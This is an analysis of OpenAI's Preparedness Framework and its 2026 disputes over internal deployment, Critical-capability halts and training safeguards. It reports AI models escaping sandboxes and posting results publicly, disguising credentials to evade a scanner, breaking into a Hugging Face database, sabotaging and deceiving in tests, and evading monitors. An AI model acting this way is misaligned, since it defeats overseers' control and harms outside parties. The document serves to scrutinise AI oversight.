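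Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this. If employees then give the model 50,000 tasks a week, they can expect it to do something seriously harmful in about five of them. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would be even harder to catch.

To address part of this problem, version 2 suggests training an agent to be as hostile as possible and checking whether the monitors detect it. This tests oversight better than waiting for a model to misbehave on its own, because the testers know there is something to find. Version 2 also lists "undermining safeguards" as a Research Category. OpenAI may require a safety case that holds up despite this if it finds that a model with High capability is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards.

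Stein-Perlman thought oversight and restrictions on access could work, but expected deep flaws in how OpenAI would assess them. He also objected that OpenAI could choose which claims to rely on. A company in a hurry could choose the claim that is easiest to support. For an agent that does long tasks, the easiest claim is unlikely to be that it lacks autonomy. Employees will often want to give the agent more access, which makes restrictions harder to rely on. OpenAI would then have to rely on oversight or on the model's good behaviour.

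### Does High cyber capability suffice?

Version 2 does not make clear whether every model with High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, or only those that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a major cyberattack.

The wording of the requirement suggests that High cyber capability is enough to trigger it. OpenAI's table of Tracked Categories lists the misalignment safeguards among the requirements at this threshold, with no further condition. The list of five claims supports the same interpretation, because it includes "lack of autonomous capability" as a way to meet the cybersecurity requirement. If only autonomous models needed the safeguards, a model without autonomy would already be exempt, and OpenAI would not need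 this claim. The claim makes more sense if OpenAI must write a Safeguards Report for every High model and may argue there that the model lacks autonomy.

In the same table, however, OpenAI describes the risk that a model could bypass the company's sandboxes and monitors "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and so weaken OpenAI's control over all other risks. Misalignment safeguards mainly address this risk, so OpenAI may well have thought them unnecessary for a model that cannot act alone for long.

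OpenAI's table of Research Categories offers some support for this view. As a potential response to long-range autonomy, OpenAI would require a misalignment Safeguards Report for any model that also has High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, so the requirement would depend on the combination. But this response could just extend the safeguards to autonomous models with High capability in biology or self-improvement, while cyber capability would still be enough by itself to require them.

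Stein-Perlman noticed the problem soon after version 2 came out. He wrote that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that these safeguards might be required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. He also doubted that OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy, since it had not firmly committed to testing for the Research Categories.

The literal wording favours the stricter interpretation, although OpenAI may have meant the narrower one. The main practical difference is what happens when OpenAI is unsure whether a model is autonomous. If cyber capability is enough to require safeguards, OpenAI has to produce evidence that a High model lacks autonomy before employees use it widely. If autonomy is also necessary, OpenAI can skip the safeguards as long as it has not found autonomy, even if its tests are poor.

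### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The question of when internal use requires safeguards became urgent on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI did so because it could not rule out that the model had High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. In simulated computer networks, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

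For customers, OpenAI introduced misuse safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and a program for trusted users. Its protections for internal use were less developed. About five months earlier, it had started monitoring the models its employees used, and this monitoring had grown to cover all internal use of Codex with standard scaffolds. But it was asynchronous, so it did not check the model's actions before they took effect. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring could not prevent harm as a Safeguards Report for internal deployment would require, but thought it gave some evidence that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

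OpenAI argued that it did not need to meet this standard yet. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this autonomy and had to rely on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal.

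OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It also had no reliable way to rule out that the model was autonomous, yet it did not treat the model as autonomous. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required even under its own interpretation.

The system card's evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, when the model stopped without solving a challenge, it had often given up or asked for hints despite instructions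 not to.

The evidence about misalignment is also mixed. Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of covert deception. In Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. However, the tasks were short, and Apollo explicitly told the model to commit sabotage. The tests did not show whether it would do so on its own initiative or could avoid detection in a real company.

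A few days after the launch, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. The group also argued that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which had taken effect in January (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A violation could cost a company millions of dollars.

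OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through its full testing and governance process. It also said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's explanation, writing that he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

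Calvin probably went too far, because Stein-Perlman, a careful reader, had found the passage unclear long before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking it. But the Midas Project's criticism about timing is fair. OpenAI had almost ten months after publishing version 2 to correct the wording. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the system card for the first model to which the difference mattered, and that interpretation spared it from having to provide the safeguards. Even if OpenAI had always meant this, outsiders could not have known.

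The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. It does not appear to have announced a decision on the allegation since then.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, wrote that the models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer deny that its models had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI told the magazine that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

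The incident alone does not prove that OpenAI broke the rule on internal deployment, because the models were taking a test rather than doing everyday work for staff. But one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classed as High in cybersecurity. If that model also had long-range autonomy, even OpenAI's own interpretation of the rule required misalignment safeguards for large-scale use by staff.

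### Why OpenAI paused a model for long tasks

OpenAI had also encountered problems with a model it used internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model that can work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

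The model soon behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI told it to share its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submitting them to a public website. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results publicly. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner and said openly that it was doing so.

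These incidents count against several of version 2's five claims. A model that works for hours without help has some autonomy. The model failed at instruction alignment when it followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's, and version 2 gives attempts to escape a container as an example of evidence against the instruction alignment claim. Its escape from the sandbox also showed that the restrictions on its access were too weak.

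OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can together lead to something the user would not allow. If the monitor finds a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. The monitor is therefore more useful for preventing harm than the asynchronous system OpenAI had described in February.

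OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and, in the account it published several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

The results are encouraging but hard to assess from outside, because OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the detection rate. It tested the safeguards on situations it already knew about, so they may do less well against a new kind of failure. When OpenAI recreated a situation, the model did not necessarily repeat its original behaviour. The absence of serious incidents is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected them.

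OpenAI did not mention the Preparedness Framework in this account. It described the internal use as limited, so version 2's requirement for large-scale internal deployment may not have applied. Yet the model got out of its sandbox and posted material publicly, which is a reason to require some safeguards before even a small trial.

Requiring perfect safeguards at that point would be a mistake, though, because OpenAI learned which tests it needed by watching employees use the model and could not have designed all of them in advance. A sensible rule would require monitoring and a reliable way to pause the model from the first day of staff use, and stronger evidence before use expands. OpenAI did roughly this after the pause, but version 2 does not require it for small deployments.

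### Internal use in the Frontier Governance Framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for regulators in May 2026, does not clearly fill this gap. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI did not explain which cases. As worded, it also leaves out harm from an employee who misuses a model, or from an agent that makes a mistake without evading control.

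For the internal uses it covers, this document assesses danger more directly than version 2's cybersecurity threshold does. It divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, based on how well the model works alone, how well it deceives people, and whether it might act without authorization. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks reliably but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where someone prompts it to. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

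A model could reach Tier 2 without being High in cybersecurity, for example by being very good at hiding flaws in research code but poor at breaking into other computers. Version 2's cybersecurity requirement would not cover such a model. But OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and did not specify which safeguards each one requires. It may approve a model for internal use "where applicable" if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must then document its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

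OpenAI has designated the new document as its official framework under the California law, so a future complaint about internal safeguards, like the Midas Project's, might now depend mainly on its wording. The document commits OpenAI to less than the cybersecurity requirement in version 2, which at least specifies a capability and a type of deployment that together make safeguards compulsory.

OpenAI promised in February to clarify its position on long-range autonomy in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, but does not appear to have changed the ambiguous wording yet.

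## What Critical capability requires during development

Both versions of the framework impose some duties while OpenAI is training a model, before employees can use it. If the model has High capability, OpenAI must protect it from theft. If it has Critical capability, OpenAI may have to stop developing it. The company first faced this possibility in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity.

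### Protecting a High model from theft

In the beta, OpenAI promised to strengthen its security if a model reached "high" risk before mitigation, or if OpenAI forecast that one would. The stronger security had to be ready "by the time we hit" that level.

Version 2 requires models that cross the High threshold to have "appropriate security controls as they are developed". This could mean that these models must have the controls throughout their development. OpenAI cannot know in advance which models will cross the threshold, so it would have to protect every promising model from the start. The phrase could also mean that the controls become compulsory once OpenAI finds that a model has crossed the threshold. A thief could then steal the weights after the model gained the capability but before a test revealed it. Version 2 commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely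 to cross a threshold, but it drops the beta's deadline for finishing them.

OpenAI may be more cautious in practice than this wording requires. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it wrote that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'" capability in cybersecurity. If it also protects each new model accordingly, the ambiguity matters little.

Version 2 describes security controls in much more detail than the beta. The beta gave a few examples, such as restricting access to a short list of people, and left the assessment to OpenAI's security team. An appendix to version 2 lists practices OpenAI will require for High models. Employees get only the access their jobs require and log in with multi-factor authentication. Several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure, and staff are on call at all hours to respond to incidents. OpenAI also promises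 to publish summaries of its security audit findings.

Most of these are sensible practices for any large company with valuable data. The appendix does not specify which attackers the controls must withstand, although keeping out a foreign intelligence agency is far harder than keeping out a criminal gang. Two companies with very different levels of protection could therefore both plausibly claim to follow version 2's list. The beta was better on this point because its scenarios tied security to the groups most likely to steal a particular model.

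### The beta's limit on further development

Under the beta, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its score after mitigation was "high" or below. If a model was "critical" before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would be, the company had to have measures to reduce the risk ready by the time the model reached that level. OpenAI exempted "safety-enhancing development" from the limit, but it would continue to make the model more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

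The beta separately required evidence that a model would not start critical-level tasks uninstructed. A model could meet this condition and still launch a devastating cyberattack whenever a thief or a disloyal employee asked for one, so OpenAI would have needed its security rules to deal with that danger.

The beta illustrates how OpenAI meant to apply the limit with a scenario in which a model is forecast to reach "critical" cyber risk within six months. Once the SAG and the chief executive accept the forecast, OpenAI stops training the model until it has mitigations that will keep the risk at "high" or below. It also strengthens security against all the groups that might now want to steal the model. The team tests the model every month, with and without the mitigations. After an outside audit confirms the results, OpenAI may do the training it expects to make the model "critical".

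The scenario is stricter than the rule, which only required the mitigations to be ready when the model reached the level. In the scenario, OpenAI stops training as soon as its leadership accepts the forecast, which could be months earlier. The final step suggests a milder reading, in which OpenAI only has to delay the training that would take the model to that level. Under both readings, OpenAI would act on a forecast, before the dangerous model existed.

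The rule was weak because it relied on the post-mitigation score, which was an even poorer guide to safety during development than at release. Researchers may work with versions of a model that do not refuse dangerous requests, and isolating the model from the internet would protect people without changing its test answers.

Stein-Perlman welcomed the general approach in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023), posted the day the beta came out. He wrote that it was good to make development, as well as deployment and security, depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way". Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the thresholds for "critical" seemed too high and warned that "if you get this wrong all could be lost". A limit on development that starts at "critical" does not protect against a disaster that a "high" model causes during training.

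### The halt clause in version 2

Version 2 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk from a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. These safeguards must work against malicious people inside and outside the company, and against the model itself if it is misaligned. OpenAI extended the need for additional safeguards to models it forecasts will reach Critical capability.

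The table of Tracked Categories adds a stronger rule. For each category, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The cybersecurity entry refers to specifying "standards", but this does not seem to change the meaning.

Read literally, the clause ends the halt once OpenAI has finished writing the standard, even if the company does not yet meet it. Suppose OpenAI decides that a Critical model may run only on isolated computers, under a monitor that can stop it within a minute. The company has the computers but has not built the monitor. The clause would no longer prevent OpenAI from training the model further, because the company has specified the safeguards it needs.

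The general rule on Critical models would still prevent this, because a monitor that has been specified but not built does not reduce any risk. Together, the two rules require OpenAI to specify the standard and then meet it before development continues. This order is useful because a company that builds its safeguards first can set the standard at whatever level they reach, and so avoid finding that they fall short.

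OpenAI also did not explain who has to approve the standard or whether the public will see it. Unlike the beta, version 2 makes no exception for work that improves safety. Read strictly, the clause would stop OpenAI from training a Critical model to refuse dangerous requests, which could be one of the most useful things to do with it.

OpenAI had not written the standard when it published version 2. The appendices describe safeguards and security controls for High capability only. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The halt clause therefore makes most sense as a stopgap to keep OpenAI from going ahead if a model reached Critical capability before the update was ready. This happened with Astra almost 16 months later.

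The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such stopgap. Its highest tier of cyber risk has almost the same definition as Critical capability in version 2. But no clause requires OpenAI to halt development, and OpenAI may approve continued development of a model if the remaining risk is acceptable, without first having to specify a standard for that tier.

### Why OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

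OpenAI issued its warning about Astra on 7 August 2026, only six months after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* emphasized that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's explanation of its decision on 1 September closely follows the first criterion.

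The most direct evidence came from experiments described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and supervised by the company's security experts. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used software and standard research tools. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that work on parts of a task. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

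In the first experiment, Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran code on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, within 12 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to give an ordinary account full control.

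The automated test results were consistent with this, though some were less reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two unreported flaws.

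Irregular, the outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

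Whether Astra can break into "many" hardened critical systems is therefore debatable. OpenAI published details of two successes against hardened software, but Irregular's results suggest that the model still could not break into the best-protected targets. OpenAI could have argued that Astra was only High and avoided the stricter duties, but it chose the more cautious classification.

The beta's equivalent threshold was higher. It required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which nobody has shown that Astra can do. Unless Astra met the other condition, about new kinds of attack, it would probably have been only "high" under the beta. The beta's description of that level fits the browser experiment well. OpenAI could then have continued to develop Astra as long as it protected the model from theft. Version 2 is stricter than the beta on this point, which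 partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI has not reported stopping all work on Astra at any point. The table shows what it announced about the model's development.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra's cyber capability | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses internal activities that do not meet its new security requirements |
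| 18 August | May be Critical | Some training and tests meet the requirements; many other workloads remain paused |
| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI reports that it has delayed "parts of" development over several weeks |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI begins to release the model |

The new requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI presented them as a way to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", so it clearly intended to continue. OpenAI linked one of that summer's best-known pauses, a two-week halt to certain training, mainly to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

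OpenAI could defend the partial pause by pointing out that it did not class Astra as Critical until 1 September. The halt clause appears beside the definition of Critical capability, so it may not apply to a model that was only suspected of reaching that level. By the time OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, it believed its safeguards were good enough for release.

This defence is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI treats uncertainty elsewhere. It classed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that they had reached that level, a practice the *Frontier Governance Framework* attributes to "an abundance of caution". If a company can avoid a halt by leaving a model's classification open for three and a half weeks, the clause offers little protection.

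A better defence is that OpenAI had already specified what a possible Critical model needed. On 7 August, it referred to "strengthened security control requirements" and paused the activities that did not meet them. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the halt had ended, and OpenAI applied the framework correctly by pausing only the work that did not comply.

But the standard may not have been complete by then. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, and gave some examples. It did not say that these requirements amounted to a Critical standard. It did not mention the halt clause in that post, in its first warning about Astra or in *Path to Astra*.

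Pausing part of the work was not a halt to further development in the ordinary meaning of the words. OpenAI therefore complied with version 2 only if it had an adequate standard in place by 7 August, which outsiders cannot confirm. Its actions look more like the beta's approach, in which safety work continues and other development depends on whether the company considers it safe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

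The partial pause may still have been better for safety than a complete halt. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect limits on what it may do, which a strict reading of the clause would have forbidden. But OpenAI decided for itself which work was safe enough to continue, at a time when it wanted to release the model. A halt that lasts until a written standard exists leaves less room for such judgments.

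News reports paid little attention to this question. Help Net Security said that OpenAI would delay deployment or add safeguards under the framework if a risk was unacceptable, but did not mention the duty to halt development. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release and paused some training, and asked whether the new precautions would be enough for more powerful models.

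### Whether a Critical standard exists

OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before or after it released Astra. The closest text is a passage in *Path to Astra* on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI's safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to attack hardened targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes without permission.

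These goals do not define how well a safeguard has to perform. For example, OpenAI did not specify how quickly it must contain a misaligned model or how much effort a skilled attacker should need to get past its protections. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a safeguard meets the standard or only improves on the previous safeguard.

According to the system card, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and monitored every use of the model that involved tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. New versions had to pass an alignment test before employees could use them, and OpenAI restricted their use at first, then made them more widely available as coding agents. OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". This wording is compatible with both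 sides of the earlier dispute over whether High cyber capability alone is enough to require these safeguards.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these measures would be compulsory for the next Critical model. Version 2 already lists encryption among its controls for High models, so using it for Astra does not by itself distinguish Critical from High. The alignment test is a more significant addition, but OpenAI could drop it or lower the passing score without breaking any published rule.

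The internal Safeguards Report for Astra may contain a more precise standard. OpenAI published only a summary, explaining that some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the exact workings of a monitor secret, but a weaker one for not stating who must approve further training or what kinds of evidence they need first.

OpenAI has more time to prepare in biology. Astra scored below the provisional Critical thresholds on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. The company has already begun to develop four detailed scenarios of how a Critical model could contribute to a biological attack. A two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts also helped it expand the list of safeguards it is considering. If OpenAI turns this work into a written standard before a model reaches the threshold, it will have followed the order that version 2 intended.

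### The evidence for releasing Astra

The condition for releasing a Critical model is the same as for a High one. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra met it for the public launch, after a recommendation from the SAG. OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar finding for the weeks in August when it was still developing the model, although version 2 also requires sufficient safeguards during development.

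The evidence on safeguards against malicious users was fairly strong. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies tried to break the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These results suggest that an attacker would have to work hard to find a similar weakness, but some may remain.

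OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. When a user with ordinary access asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, Astra completed the task in 2.4% of tests. It did so in 92% of tests for users in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted security workers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the released model was limited to defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws.

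OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that these restrictions would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect themselves. A security team, for example, may need to exploit a flaw in its own software to find out how urgently to fix it. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security.

The case that Astra would not cause harm on its own was less certain. OpenAI tested whether the model would attack the security systems around it when given very difficult or impossible hacking tasks, as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

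Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that Astra may recognize when it is being tested. Another is that there were still serious flags, though half as many, and a model with Critical cyber capability could do great damage in a single incident.

Monitoring is supposed to catch the failures that alignment training does not prevent, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. UK AISI also found that Astra has abilities that could help it avoid detection, but did not have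 time to finish testing the model as an agent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, also highlights that Astra is harder to monitor.

OpenAI stressed that Astra evaded monitors mainly when researchers instructed it to. This is somewhat reassuring, as is the fact that Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the case for release then depends heavily on Astra's good behaviour, since the monitors are least reliable against a model that is trying to deceive them. The external monitor also runs alongside the model instead of checking each action first, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

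Under the beta, OpenAI might have reached different decisions about the two forms of access. The version for ordinary users refuses so many cyber requests that it could have scored "medium" after mitigation, which would have allowed OpenAI to release it. Astra with Daybreak Blue would probably have remained "high", so OpenAI could have offered that access only by counting user vetting as a mitigation.

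## Safety requirements for frontier training runs

Apart from protection against theft, version 2 requires safeguards during development only if a model reaches Critical capability. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI had not publicly classed as Critical caused harm outside the company during a test. OpenAI responded with new rules for training and testing, but it does not appear to have added them to the Preparedness Framework yet.

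### The gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of unreleased AI agents that lacked the usual safeguards against misuse. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database.

The agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and on "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI later called this second model Internal Model 1. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü recounts in *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* that OpenAI used the model only for research and, in its report of 26 August, described the model as central to the incident.

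OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and removing the model's refusals does not change that rating. OpenAI does not appear to have published a level for Internal Model 1, but it was more capable than Sol, so it was probably at least High. OpenAI probably did not consider it Critical at the time, because the company's first announcement that a model might have reached that level came in August and concerned Astra, which had no part in the incident.

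Version 2 requires security controls during the development of a model with High cyber capability, misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment (at least if the model is also autonomous), and misuse safeguards before external deployment. A model under test may not have reached either kind of deployment, in which case only the security controls apply, and these mainly protect the model from theft. No clause clearly requires OpenAI to protect other companies from such a model during a test.

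Version 2 also requires such tests. To measure a model's abilities, OpenAI has to test a version that rarely refuses and has the best available tools, so a capability test can be one of the riskiest things it does with a model before release. It also has to run the test before it knows which safeguards the result will trigger, so a rule that bases safeguards on measured capability is weakest before OpenAI finishes testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

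Version 2's definition of severe harm leaves another gap, because the break-in fell far short of that definition. Even if the framework had required safeguards during tests, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely, without showing that its agents would stay out of other companies' computers. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

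Sözcü, citing emails obtained by the *New York Times*, reports that two employees warned senior managers that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. Managers told staff to run the tests as quickly as possible so that the models could launch on time. Version 2 has the SAG review the results of capability tests, but it does not require anyone to approve the tests beforehand.

### The August slowdown and the planned rewrite

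Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller training runs and looked for more evidence of alignment. According to *Path to Astra*, that hold ended on 28 August.

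In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a blunter reason for the slowdown than the official announcement gave. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to stop training a High model for this reason. Its duty to halt development depends on Critical capability, so at least part of the slowdown went beyond what the framework required.

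OpenAI also introduced a rule that applies before any deployment. It requires monitoring during any reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This rule would have covered the July test. OpenAI still has to judge whether an unfinished model is as capable as Sol, but it can avoid most mistakes by assuming that every new flagship model is that capable. The rule also applies to models that OpenAI never plans to release.

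The stricter security rules work in a similar way. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed with their workloads until those workloads met the new requirements, however long that took. This is closer to a condition for training than anything in version 2 for High models.

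In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The revision would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and better account for future models' capabilities and the environments they operate in. The Free Press Journal reports that the company was also adding safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up post-training, the later phase of training that includes reinforcement learning.

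Most news reports called this a rewrite. OpenAI had replaced the framework's risk scores and release rule in April 2025, so Constantin made it sound older than it is by writing that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The basic method of choosing safeguards by measuring capability does date from the beta, and the July incident showed that method's limits.

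OpenAI did not publish draft wording or a date for the revision, or say whether it would keep the High and Critical thresholds. It could keep both and add separate requirements for training, which would be a much smaller change than the headlines suggested.

### The halt in September

On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives a consistent restart date of 1 October. Singh's report for Reuters dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably an error.

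The September halt was broader than the two-week summer pause because it also covered evaluations and models not intended for deployment. OpenAI stopped before classifying the model. When it resumed, it barred frontier training runs from accessing the live internet.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected with its agents, so the Hugging Face breach was far from unique. Singh also reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. They announced this three weeks after training resumed. Their findings show that OpenAI's own checks had missed some weaknesses, but not that it restarted too early.

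### Safety cases before training

During the halt, on 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. They call for structured safety documentation before a company carries out such a run. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally be a safety case, which is already common in other industries where failures can be deadly.

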